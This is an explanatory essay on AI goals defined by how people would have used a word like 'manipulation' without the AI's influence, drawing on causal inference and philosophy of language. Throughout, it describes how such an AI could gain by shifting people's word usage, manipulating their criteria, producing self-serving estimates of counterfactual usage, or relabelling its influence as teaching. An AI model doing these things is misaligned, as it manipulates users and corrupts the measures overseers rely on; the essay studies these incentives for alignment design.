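# Estimating how people would have used their words without an AI's influence

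## Goals that depend on how people use words

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people want. Designers have to state part of what people want in ordinary words, and some of those words are hard to define. For example, a designer may want an AI not to manipulate people, but manipulation has no agreed definition, and a list of forbidden sentences would miss most cases. The designer can instead leave the word undefined and tell the AI to avoid whatever people call manipulation. This is a *deferential goal*, a goal stated with a word that means whatever some group of people use it to mean.

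An AI that talks to people can change how they use words, and so can change what its own goal permits. Some proposals therefore tie the goal to *counterfactual usage*, the way people would have applied the word without a specified AI influence, so that the AI gains nothing by changing how they use it. But nobody observes counterfactual usage, so someone, possibly the AI itself, has to estimate it from records that the AI has already helped to shape.

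Something close to a deferential goal already guides one deployed system, the AI company Anthropic's Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, which states the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says that an ethical term left unspecified should mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". It briefly defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and it gives one warning sign, which is influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing. Beyond that, it asks Claude to draw the lines from its understanding of human ethics. The goal is not purely deferential, since the document leaves room for a true ethics that ordinary speakers could get wrong, and it does not use a vote to decide what a term covers. Although the document relies on normal usage, it also warns that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging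 them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society.

Philosophers disagree about whether usage fixes meaning. In the externalist tradition of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head. For example, "water" refers to H2O, and not to some other chemical that looks and tastes the same, because H2O is what figured in the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this tradition to the output of language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, while Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, disputes that a word's history generally determines what it refers to. If "manipulation" works like "water", a whole population could misapply it. A deferential goal doesn't depend on which view is right, because it is defined by how people apply the word. The designer can measure how they apply it, but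 the AI can also influence it.

### Why the goal rewards changing the word

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. The definition does not refer to motives. Under this definition, an AI that earns reward by sending messages, but may send only those that people do not call manipulation, has an incentive to make people less likely to call a message manipulation.

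*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model in which an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the AI's score at each step is Bob's rating at that step, its best policy over any run longer than two steps is to convert him and keep showing him the theories, because the later ratings outweigh the initial loss. The model concerns preferences, not words, but the same reasoning applies to an AI whose score depends on what Bob calls manipulation. It would take a loss once to change how he uses the word, then gain at every later step.

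Fixing a word's meaning as of the day of deployment creates a different problem. Carroll and colleagues studied the equivalent for preferences and call the problem reward lock-in. An AI that is always scored by a person's initial preferences has reason to serve them, even if they were bad preferences that the person was about to give up. If a person starts as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories. Likewise, a fixed meaning of "manipulation" would ignore anything people later learnt about new persuasion techniques. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight ways of scoring an AI when preferences change. Every one either tended towards undesirable influence or was so risk-averse that in many settings only inaction counted as optimal.

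Counterfactual usage is meant to avoid both of these failures. It allows the word to keep changing for people's own reasons and excludes only the changes the AI caused.

### How the counterfactual cuts the reward

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a plain deferential goal, one path in the graph runs from the AI's actions to people's usage, and then to the AI's reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) relies on a theorem that a causal graph allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if some path runs from the action, through that variable, to the reward. The paper proposes removing this path by computing the reward from the value the variable would have had if the AI had taken some default action, since the AI's actual action has no arrow into that value.

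They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent whose reward is calculated as if the person were still standing on the path gets nothing from the short way, whatever it does to the person, so it takes the long way.

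However, an AI with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In a simulated recommendation service, Farquhar and colleagues scored recommenders as if users' tastes had taken their "natural" course. Tastes still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, because the simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see. An AI with a counterfactual goal could similarly weaken the meaning of "manipulation" gradually as a side effect of ordinary conversation, even if it gained nothing from the change.

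The remedy also requires someone to supply the substitute value. Farquhar and colleagues list three sources: a simulation of what would have happened under a default policy, a rule for how the variable evolves if left alone, or the variable's present value held fixed. They concede that beyond a single time step, experiments alone do not identify the effects they need, meaning that even unlimited experimental data, together with the stated assumptions, would not fix those effects uniquely. They also require that the substitute value not depend on anything the AI's action affects. That condition may fail if the AI estimates the value itself from evidence that its behaviour alters.

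### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. An AI is forbidden to do anything that people would have called "manipulation" if the AI had not influenced them. An act counts as manipulation if at least 50% of speakers would have applied the word to it without that influence. The AI earns reward by sending a certain kind of personalised message. Before the AI was deployed, 70% of speakers called such a message manipulation, and three years later 40% do. Of the quarter of speakers who have had no exposure to the AI, 64% apply the word, compared with 32% of the rest.

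| Speakers | Share of population | Apply the word today | Would apply it today without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 25% | 64% | 64%, if exposed speakers have not affected them |
| Exposed | 75% | 32% | not recorded |
| All | 100% | 40% | not recorded |

The 40% for the whole population is the weighted average of the two groups (0.25 × 64 + 0.75 × 32). It describes current usage, but the goal depends on the counterfactual share. The AI may send the message if that share is also 40%, but not if it is 70%.

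Either number has a plausible explanation. Perhaps people were getting used to tailored messages from every shop and charity, and would have stopped calling them manipulation even without the AI. Such a change in usage is *natural drift*. Or perhaps usage changed only because the AI kept telling three quarters of the population that such messages were friendly reminders.

### Two answers for every speaker

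Statisticians have a standard notation for this. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which builds on work by Donald Rubin, gives every unit in a study two *potential outcomes*. Here the units are speakers. Y_t(u) is what speaker u does after exposure to the AI, and Y_c(u) is what the same speaker does without it, with 1 for applying the word and 0 for not applying it. The effect of the AI on that speaker is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." A textbook passage, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years under the standard treatment and one under a new operation, but whose doctors will learn only one of those numbers.

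A counterfactual goal demands slightly less than this. It does not need the AI's effect on each speaker, only the average of Y_c over all of them. Unfortunately Y_c is the half that is missing for every exposed speaker. Let q stand for the share of exposed speakers who would have applied the word today without the AI. If the unexposed figure is sound, then

counterfactual share = 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × q = 16% + 0.75q.

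If q is 32%, the same as the current share among exposed speakers, the AI had no net effect and the counterfactual share is 40%. If q is 72%, the counterfactual share is 70%. It exceeds 50% once q is a little over 45%. Interviewing more exposed speakers about how they use the word today would make the 32% figure more precise but wouldn't help estimate q.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. His "scientific solution" assumes that something stays constant, as when a researcher expects equipment to give the same reading now as it did earlier. In the example, usage before deployment then serves as the estimate of counterfactual usage today, which gives 70%. His "statistical solution" uses some units to estimate the average for others, rather than estimating individual outcomes. If the unexposed quarter is representative of everyone, the estimate is 64%. The message would be forbidden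 under either figure. But both figures rest on assumptions that Holland describes as untestable, and each has an obvious weakness.

The weak spot of the 70% is natural drift. Three years is long enough for a word to move by itself.

The 64% is vulnerable to *confounding*, which occurs when something affects both exposure to the AI and word use, making their association misleading about the AI's effect. In a causal graph, a confounder is a node with arrows into both exposure and usage. Suppose that people who work in sales took up the AI early and had always been slow to call persuasion "manipulation". Exposed speakers would then apply the word less often than unexposed ones even if the AI had never changed anyone's usage, so the unexposed would be a poor guide to what the exposed would have said without the AI. This is why Holland stresses the importance of how units come to be exposed. An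 experimenter who assigns exposure at random removes the arrow from occupation to exposure, but in the example people chose for themselves whether to use the AI.

Even the recorded percentages depend on how people are asked, so anyone measuring usage has to choose how to ask. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticizes most alignment work for treating human preferences as fixed targets even though AI systems help to form them. It also reviews research in which asking people about their preferences helps to form them too, with survey answers shifting with the wording and order of the questions. A survey that asks "Is this message manipulation?" right after a question about fraud may well get a higher percentage than one that asks it without the fraud question.

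### Where the estimator's assumptions enter

When records leave a question open, an estimator fills the gap with a *prior*, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the data. Take two hypotheses. On one, q is 32%, the drift was natural, and the counterfactual share is 40%. On the other, q is 72%, the AI caused the drift, and the counterfactual share is 70%. Suppose that both predict exactly the shares on record, which are 70% before deployment and 64% and 32% now. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the hypotheses after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. That ratio is 1 here, so the odds don't change. A reasoner who began at 80% for natural drift ends at 80%, and one who began at 20% ends at 20%. Richer records might make it possible to tell the hypotheses apart, but on these figures the decision to send the message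 depends entirely on the prior, which is the AI's own if the AI does the estimating.

An AI's estimate may be *self-serving*, meaning that it errs in the direction that lets the AI do more of what it is rewarded for. An estimate of 40% is self-serving if the true counterfactual share is 70%, but not if the true share is 40%, even if the result is convenient for the AI. The term doesn't imply a plan, deceit or awareness of the error. It implies even less than the thin notion of intent used by Farquhar and colleagues, on which an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. Training that rewards sending messages could favour habits of estimation that permit more messages, without the AI ever being aware of it. The term also applies to people. If a company profits from the messages and wrongly concludes, after an honest study, that the public would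 have come to agree with them anyway, its estimate is self-serving.

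## What "how people would have used the word" can mean

Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the *estimand*. In the invented example, the estimand was the share of speakers who would have called a certain message "manipulation" without the AI's influence. But "how people would have used the word" could also mean how often people would have said it, or what they would have judged after thinking the case over. The same message could count as manipulation under one of these meanings and not under another, so the designer has to choose one before anyone can estimate it.

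### How often, to what, and after how much thought

*Frequency* is how often a group would have used the word without the AI, say per million words written in a given year. It is the easiest quantity to measure, because a computer can count a word in any large body of text, but it is also the least connected to the word's meaning. After an election scandal, people might write "manipulation" three times as often while applying it to the same things as before. If the word became rarer, a count couldn't show whether people had stopped applying it to tailored messages or had just stopped discussing them.

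*Application* concerns which cases people apply the word to. For any one case, it is the share of a group who would say, if asked, that the word fits. Measuring it takes a survey with a fixed list of cases. It comes closer to meaning because it approximates a word's *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. Putnam warns in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that even an extension is an idealisation, since most words have borderline cases. He suggests that a formal account would need "fuzzy" sets, to which things can belong by degrees. The share of speakers who apply a word to a case doesn't measure that degree. If 50% call a message manipulation, half the speakers may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or every speaker may find it borderline and answer more or less at random. A researcher can tell these apart only by asking people more than once or by asking how sure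 they are.

*Reflective judgement* is the share who would apply the word after careful thought and with the relevant facts. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* proposes a roughly similar definition of reference itself. Under its "dispositional doctrine of reference", a term refers to a kind of thing if its users would probably apply it to all and only things of that kind under ideal conditions, which include clear thinking, plenty of time and access to all relevant evidence. If that doctrine is right, reflective judgement comes as close to a word's meaning as people's answers can. But it is hard to measure, because a researcher can give people time to think and a fact sheet, but not all relevant evidence. The counterfactual version also combines two unobserved conditions, since it is about what people would have said if the AI had been absent and they had reflected. Even the unexposed speakers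 in the example have given only their ordinary answers, without this kind of reflection.

Suppose that without the AI, people would write "manipulation" 8 times per million words instead of today's 12. When asked, 70% of them would apply the word to the message, but only 45% would still do so after learning how the sender wrote it. If a message is forbidden when more than 50% of people would call it manipulation, this one is forbidden when we measure application but permitted when we measure reflective judgement. The frequency figures don't affect the decision, although they are the easiest for a researcher to collect.

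### Whose usage, at what date, and without what

The designer must also say whose usage counts. Putnam points out that most people who talk about gold cannot tell it from a good imitation and rely on others who can, which he calls the division of linguistic labour. Other words, such as "chair", have no experts. If "manipulation" is like "gold" in this way, the designer might survey psychologists or consumer lawyers rather than the whole public. The AI should not be able to change who belongs to the chosen group. "People who often use the word" is a bad choice because an AI could discourage people who apply the word most strictly from using it. "Everyone who was an adult on the day of deployment" is safer, but leaves out anyone who grows up later.

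Counterfactual usage differs from past usage in its date, and both differ from idealised usage. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that passes every test for gold known in Archimedes' day but fails modern ones. Past usage is what Archimedes said, and he would have called the metal gold. Idealised usage is what he would have said with better information. Putnam thinks that if someone had shown Archimedes the metal behaving unlike the rest of his gold and explained why, he would have agreed that it wasn't gold. If a merchant had campaigned to have the metal called gold, counterfactual usage would be what the Greeks would have said a century later without the merchant. They might still have called it gold, if nobody had found a better test, or they might not.

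"Without the AI" is ambiguous too. It could mean that this one system never came out, that no such systems existed, or that the system answered at random. Suppose ten similar AIs have together reduced the share of people who call the message manipulation from 70% to 40%. If one of them had never come out, its users would mostly have turned to the other nine, and the share might be 41%. If each AI is compared only with a world that lacks that one AI, each would be allowed to send the message, even though together the ten caused the drop. Comparing with a world that has no such systems avoids this problem, but that world is much less like the real one, and people in it would have got their ideas about manipulation from somewhere else. Random answers would remove the AI's aims but not its influence, since even random recommendations shifted people's tastes in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues.

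### Two ways of imagining the AI away

Once the designer has chosen an absence, they still have to specify how it came about. A *structural causal model* makes this precise. It consists of equations that each compute one variable from its causes, plus background variables that the model does not explain. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) distinguishes two ways to use such a model. An *interventional* counterfactual keeps the background variables as they were and overrides an equation, while a *backtracking* counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background variables so that the equations produce the imagined event.

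Their example has three equations, with a background variable U for each:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z.

The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. Suppose we want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. For the interventional answer, we replace the equation for Y with Y = 3 and recompute. X stays at 1, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. For the backtracking answer, X + U_Y must equal 3, which can happen in many ways. If U_Y rises to 2, Z is again 3. If X rises to 2 instead, Z is 4, and if each rises by a half, Z is 3.5. To choose between these answers, the modeller must also judge which changes to the background are more likely.

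Let X be how keen firms are on targeted selling, Y how widely people use the AI, and Z how readily they accept tailored messages. An interventional absence removes the AI but leaves firms as keen as they were. A backtracking absence might suppose that firms never wanted such an AI. People in that society might object more to tailored messages for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the estimate would then wrongly include a change caused by commercial culture as part of the AI's effect. A counterfactual goal is meant to exclude only what the AI caused, so it needs the interventional version.

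von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a result that strengthens this point. If two models give the same solution for every setting of the background, they give the same backtracking answers, even if their causal arrows differ. For example, a model in which the AI changes usage and one in which a third factor drives both can be indistinguishable by backtracking. Backtracking does have the advantage of needing less knowledge of the equations, and von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis, where the question is what must have been different for an event not to occur.

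The distinction also matters when estimating counterfactual usage by asking people to imagine it. According to experiments the paper reviews, most people don't backtrack when asked directly about the effects of an imagined change, but they are more likely to when asked to consider its causes. They also take cues from the exact wording, so "How would you use this word if nobody had ever wanted to build AI?" may get a different answer from "How would you use this word if the launch had been cancelled?"

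### Kripke: people are disposed to make mistakes

A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to shatter when struck. Application data, actual or counterfactual, record dispositions to use a word. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke has an imaginary sceptic argue that dispositions cannot fix what anyone means. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* presents it, one of the sceptic's arguments runs roughly as follows:

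1. Suppose that what a speaker means by a word is whatever fits the answers she is disposed to give.
2. People are sometimes disposed to give wrong answers. A speaker might reliably answer "10" to "6 + 5" and "11" to "6 + 6".
3. By premise 1, those answers fit what she means, so they cannot be mistakes. She must mean something other than addition by "plus".
4. But she may well mean addition and be bad at it.

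So premise 1 is false, and what people would say can differ from what they mean. This is a serious problem for "manipulation" in particular, because some manipulation works only if its victims don't notice it, and those victims would never call it manipulation.

The sceptic also points out that dispositions are finite. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and a rule called "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Similarly, if a survey covers only written messages, the answers won't settle whether a voice that imitates the listener's mother is manipulation.

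One reply is to count only the answers people would give under good conditions. Kripke objects that some versions depend on facts we cannot know, such as how a person would add if her brain held far more matter, and that others assume she would carry out her intention to add, when whether she has that intention is the point in question. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, examines a more careful version by the philosopher Jared Warren. Warren counts a disposition to give an answer only if, when nothing is interfering with her thinking, the speaker gives that answer in the overwhelming majority of situations, and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she keeps trying.

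Berg argues that Warren's test still fails because it can't distinguish addition from a rule that requires addition except on attempts whose number is prime. Primes become rarer as the attempts go on, so the proportion of answers that break this rule also shrinks towards zero. Berg also takes up an objection that doesn't depend on odd rules. People answer differently when tired and when rested, and a theory that derives meaning from dispositions has to explain why the rested answers count without already assuming which answers are right.

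Another reply is to give up the idea that there is a correct answer beyond what people say. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes understanding meaning as agreement in dispositions rather than through criteria of correctness. This would suit an estimate built on usage data well, but it makes it hard to explain how a whole community could be mistaken. Appealing to the community also doesn't answer the sceptic because, as Blackburn objected to Kripke, a community's dispositions are finite too, and whatever seems right to the community will count as right.

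Kripke's argument is a reason not to treat the answers people would have given as a measure of what their words mean, but an estimate of those answers can still be accurate. Even if Warren's conditions don't solve the philosophical problem, they amount to a sensible survey procedure, which is to ask alert people several times and in many settings. This would remove occasional slips but not an error that everyone makes. And if tired people and rested people disagree about the message, the designer can't determine which of them the goal should follow by collecting more data.

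### Burge: the community settles what a speaker means

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who knows a good deal about his arthritis but wrongly thinks that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and dispositions to speak, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments. The word does not mean arthritis there, so when this man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is not expressing the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. He probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. Since nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, Burge concludes that what he thinks depends partly on how his community uses the word.

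A critic can reply that the patient had his own concept, which included ailments in the thigh, and that he spoke truly until the doctor changed it. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* describes two readings. On the first, the correction changes the patient's understanding of arthritis, so his earlier beliefs were not about arthritis. On the second, he was deferring to the experts all along and gave up only a false belief.

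If Burge is right, averaging everybody's answers can go wrong even when each answer is recorded perfectly. Suppose 60% of the public would apply "arthritis" to a pain in the thigh. A goal with a 50% threshold would count thigh pain as arthritis, even though most of those people would withdraw the answer once a doctor corrected them. It would be better to ask people whom they would accept correction from, and then ask those authorities. This method may not give a single answer for "manipulation", because the word has no dictionary definition that everyone accepts.

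The argument also implies that surveying people who never used an AI could miss its influence on what they mean. In Burge's example, the man's dispositions are the same in both communities but his meaning differs. So if an AI influenced only the people who write dictionaries and professional guidelines, a speaker who had never used it might mean something new by "manipulation" while giving the same survey answers as before. And if people start to accept corrections from the AI itself, asking the authorities means asking the AI, so researchers have to estimate whom people would have deferred to without it.

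### Putnam: the world settles it too

The "water" example comes from Putnam's best-known argument, in which he imagines a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a lookalike liquid he calls XYZ.

1. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell water from XYZ, and a speaker on Earth could have had an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings.
2. Yet the Earth speaker's word "water" was true of H2O and not of XYZ, and his double's was true of XYZ and not of H2O.
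3. So what is in a speaker's head does not by itself determine what the speaker's words are true of.

The second premise is the one open to question. An opponent can ask who is to say that Archimedes would have been wrong about the odd piece of metal, since he was right by the standards of his day. Putnam answers that we can say so, using the best theory available. He thinks an opponent who finds it arbitrary to judge Archimedes by a later theory should stop talking about what "gold" was true of and talk only about what people at the time were justified in calling gold. The latter is a fair description of what a usage survey can measure.

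Many philosophers now accept some form of externalism. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025). But agreement about "water" does not show what kind of word "manipulation" is. Putnam allows for exceptions. "Jade" applies to two different minerals, and some diseases have nothing in common except their symptoms. When things called by one name share no hidden structure, he says, their surface features determine whether the name applies. He also thinks a few words have a single criterion; for example, a hunter is just someone who hunts.

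If psychologists found that nearly everything people call manipulation works by one mechanism, then on Putnam's account that mechanism would determine whether a particular message was manipulation, even if speakers judged otherwise. A survey taken before the discovery would then be wrong in the same way Archimedes was, however many people it included, and informed answers would be better evidence than ordinary ones. If there is no common mechanism, data on how people ordinarily apply the word come much closer to settling what it covers.

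### True facts and changed criteria

These arguments matter most when an AI changes usage by teaching people something. Suppose again that the share of speakers who call the message manipulation falls from 70% to 40%, and that the AI caused the whole fall. In one version, people had believed that the sender searched their medical records for things they feared, and the AI correctly told them that the sender used only what they had typed into a form. In the other version, people had no false beliefs, but the AI changed their criterion for the word. They had judged messages by whether the sender exploited a weakness, and the AI persuaded them that nothing is manipulation unless it contains a lie.

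Past usage is 70% in both versions, and without drift, application without the AI is also 70% in both. Using either measure would stop the AI from sending a message that many people in the first version object to only because of a mistake. Fixing the word's meaning on the day of deployment has the same fault. Reflective judgement without the AI distinguishes the two versions, because if people had the relevant facts, 40% would apply the word in the first version and 70% in the second.

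But someone must first decide what counts as a fact. An AI could present "manipulation requires a lie" as a discovery about manipulation, just as the doctor presented a fact about arthritis. The same correction can be read as giving someone a new belief or a new concept, as the two readings of Burge's patient show.

A researcher could also ask about other cases, such as a message that does draw on medical records but contains no lie. People who had only learnt a fact about the original message should still call this one manipulation, while people who had adopted the new criterion should not. This test would not catch an AI that taught people only the true facts that made its messages look harmless. People could keep their old criteria, yet their usage would still shift in the AI's favour.

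### Removing only some of the influence

A designer might therefore want to keep the changes that came from learning and remove the others. The *total effect* of the AI on usage is the difference it makes through all paths, and a *path-specific effect* is the difference it makes through only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues cut the path from the AI's actions through usage to its reward. The paths considered here run from the AI to usage, one through people's beliefs about the message and the other through their criteria for the word.

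Suppose both routes are at work. These invented figures give the share of speakers who would call the message manipulation under each combination:

| | Beliefs people would have without the AI | Beliefs people have with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria they would have without the AI | 70% | 45% |
| Criteria they have with the AI | 60% | 40% |

In total, the AI's influence lowers the share from 70% to 40%. Removing all of that influence gives 70%, so the message is forbidden. Removing only its influence on criteria gives 45%, so the message is permitted. Changing beliefs alone lowers the share by 25 points and changing criteria alone lowers it by 10, but changing both lowers it by 30, not 35, because the same 5% of speakers would have dropped the word after either change alone.

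The 45% is much harder to estimate than the 70%. It describes people who have the beliefs they formed with the AI but the criteria they would have had without it, and nobody is in that position. A causal model can define such combinations, although von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some critics call claims about outcomes under incompatible conditions unscientific. A researcher might approximate this combination by giving unexposed people the AI's facts in a neutral leaflet. This works only if the leaflet doesn't change their criteria, but learning how a message works could easily change what a person thinks manipulation is. The researcher would then have to decide whether to keep or remove a change in criteria that came from a true belief.

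This example is also circular. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes manipulation as influence by illegitimate means. To estimate what people would have called manipulation without the AI's illegitimate influence, someone must first decide which of its influence was illegitimate, and so, on that description, which was manipulation. If the AI makes that decision, it can get from 70% to 45% without disputing any survey answers, by classifying its effect on people's beliefs as teaching.

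## When the records can settle the question

Suppose the designer decides to estimate the share of speakers who would call the message "manipulation" today if the AI had influenced nobody. In the invented example, this share was either 40% or 70%. The designer can use survey records to tell which is right only if the share is *identified*, meaning that only one value would fit both the stated assumptions and an unlimited number of such records.

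### Observing a value and setting it

The *do-operator*, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates observing that a variable has some value from making it have that value. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate it with two dice, of which an observer sees only the sum and the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the observer decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 only one time in six, as it always was:

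P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1, but P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6.

In a structural causal model, do(X = x) means overriding the equation for X, which is the interventional way of imagining the AI away.

The two kinds of probability can even lead to opposite conclusions. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, and in this population only resistant people have that symptom.

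In the manipulation example, the 64% comes from observing people who happen to be unexposed, but the goal requires the share under do(nobody exposed). An AI that chooses whom to talk to and what to talk about can make these two numbers differ, much as the doctors did.

The do-operator also assumes that removing the AI would leave every other mechanism working as before. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this autonomy and warn that it can fail, for instance when a treatment changes how researchers measure the outcome. If polling firms use the AI to sort people's answers into categories, removing it would change how the firms sort the answers as well as how people answer.

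### Four assumptions and how an AI breaks them

Records of what people did can sometimes replace an experiment. Wang and colleagues' review covers the standard conditions, and four of them matter here.

*Consistency* requires that someone who went without the AI gives the same answer they would give in the imagined world without it. This makes sense only if "without the AI" has one meaning. A survey may count people who have never opened the app as unexposed, but they may still read product pages and school handouts that the AI wrote. Their answers then show how people speak under light exposure rather than none.

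*Exchangeability* requires that, among people who are alike in the respects on record, exposure has nothing to do with how they would answer without the AI. This is the usual remedy for confounding. Suppose the worry about salespeople was right, and the survey did ask about occupation:

| Speakers | Unexposed, as share of population | Of these, apply the word | Exposed, as share of population | Of these, apply the word |
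|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sales | 5% | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Others | 20% | 70% | 40% | 39% |
| All | 25% | 64% | 75% | 32% |

Salespeople make up 40% of the population but only a fifth of the unexposed, so the 64% gives them too little weight. The *adjustment formula* takes the unexposed rate within each occupation and weights it by that occupation's share of the whole population:

counterfactual share = 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 70% = 58%.

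The message is still forbidden, though by a smaller margin. But the 58% is right only if nothing besides occupation links exposure to usage. People who hate being persuaded may avoid the AI whatever their job, and the AI may steer its conversations differently with people who object to its messages. Nobody can check this condition, called exchangeability, in the records, because it concerns how exposed speakers would have answered without exposure.

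A researcher might respond by recording more traits, such as age, education and politics. This makes exchangeability more believable but makes the third assumption, *positivity*, harder to satisfy, because it requires some unexposed people in every group. If every salesperson under 30 uses the AI, the formula can't be applied to that group because it uses the average answer of unexposed members. Finer groups are more likely to have no unexposed members, especially when the AI is popular.

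The fourth assumption is *no interference*, meaning that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's answer. Wang and colleagues say it fails for vaccination, because my chance of catching a disease depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated. Words spread between people too. If unexposed speakers have picked up the new usage from exposed colleagues, and this has lowered the unexposed rate by 10 points in each occupation, then the adjusted share should have been 68%. Such spillover makes the unexposed resemble the exposed, so an estimator that ignores it underestimates the AI's effect.

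### An AI that reacts to the usage it changes

The AI affects how people use words, and their usage also affects the AI. An AI that adapts to its users will talk about tailored messages differently with someone who calls them manipulation than with someone who doesn't. Usage on Monday affects what the AI says on Tuesday, which affects usage on Wednesday. Researchers therefore need to adjust for past usage as a confounder, but the AI's earlier behaviour has already affected it.

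Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study this loop on digital platforms, where a recommender reacts to what people watch and people watch what it recommends. They note that positivity is unlikely to hold if one adjusts for a person's entire history, especially since the platform's action may be a fixed function of that history. They therefore write the loop as two equations. With usage in place of viewing, these become:

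usage now = f(usage before) + g(AI's behaviour before) + outside shock

AI's behaviour now = h(usage now) + r(AI's behaviour before)

They want to estimate the effect g. They prove that outside shocks at two successive times are enough to identify it if the platform responds to the shocks, but one shock generally isn't enough.

The equations show why. If a single shock has just changed how people use the word, the AI's behaviour changes in response through h. Speakers with the same usage still get the same treatment, so there is no difference in treatment to compare. An earlier shock would have changed the AI's behaviour at the time, and r carries part of that change forward. Two people who now use the word in the same way may then get different treatment because they used it differently last week.

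This is encouraging because it needs no experiment and works even if the AI never acts at random. However, it requires shocks of every size that are independent over time, and effects that add up. It also assumes that each step depends only on the one before. Cheng and colleagues defend this assumption for platforms that constantly retrain, and suggest including long-standing habits in the description of a person's current state. A word learnt in childhood and used for decades is a harder case. The proof also relies on many independent histories, but the most obvious shock to how people use "manipulation", an election scandal, would reach everyone at once, so their histories would not be independent. Finally, g gives the effect of a single step, so estimating the AI's effect over three years would mean running the equations forward from deployment, and any error in them would accumulate.

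Feedback can also make a mistaken account of the world fit the data. Suppose the AI tells its users what share of people call such messages manipulation, and the actual share then becomes 20% plus half the announced figure. If the AI announces 40%, pollsters will find 40%, just as they would if announcements had no effect and the share was 40% anyway. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes an argument from the 1950s that a self-confirming forecast like this exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. It also describes a modern counterpart: under certain conditions, a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced settles at a point where retraining no longer changes it. The paper compares such points to echo chambers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies predictors that shape outcomes and still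 pass a chosen set of statistical tests on the observed data. An AI's accurate forecasts of usage therefore don't show whether it influenced that usage.

### Two histories that fit the same records

The original example recorded only percentages. Suppose the researchers had done much better and followed every speaker from before deployment until today, with no errors and no interference. They find five groups, and they know everything in this table except the last two columns:

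| Group | Share of population | Applied the word before | Exposed | Applies it today | Today without the AI, if all drift | Today without the AI, if all the AI's doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 9% | no | no | no | no | no |
| C | 24% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 30% | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| E | 21% | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Share applying the word | | 70% | | 40% | 40% | 70% |

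These groups reproduce the earlier figures for exposed and unexposed speakers. The entire fall of 30 points comes from group D.

In the drift model, exposure does not appear in the equation for today's usage. People in group D work in places where tailored messages were becoming routine. That made them stop calling such messages manipulation and also led them to take up the AI, but the AI did not affect their usage. Under do(nobody exposed), they still drop the word, and the share is 40%.

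In the AI model, only people in group D who talk to the AI change how they use the word. Under do(nobody exposed), group D keeps the word and the share is 70%.

Both models generate the same records for every speaker, so any method of estimating the counterfactual share from those records must return the same number under both models. That number is wrong under at least one of them. The share is therefore not identified, however many people the researchers follow. Mixtures of the two models would give every figure between the two models' shares.

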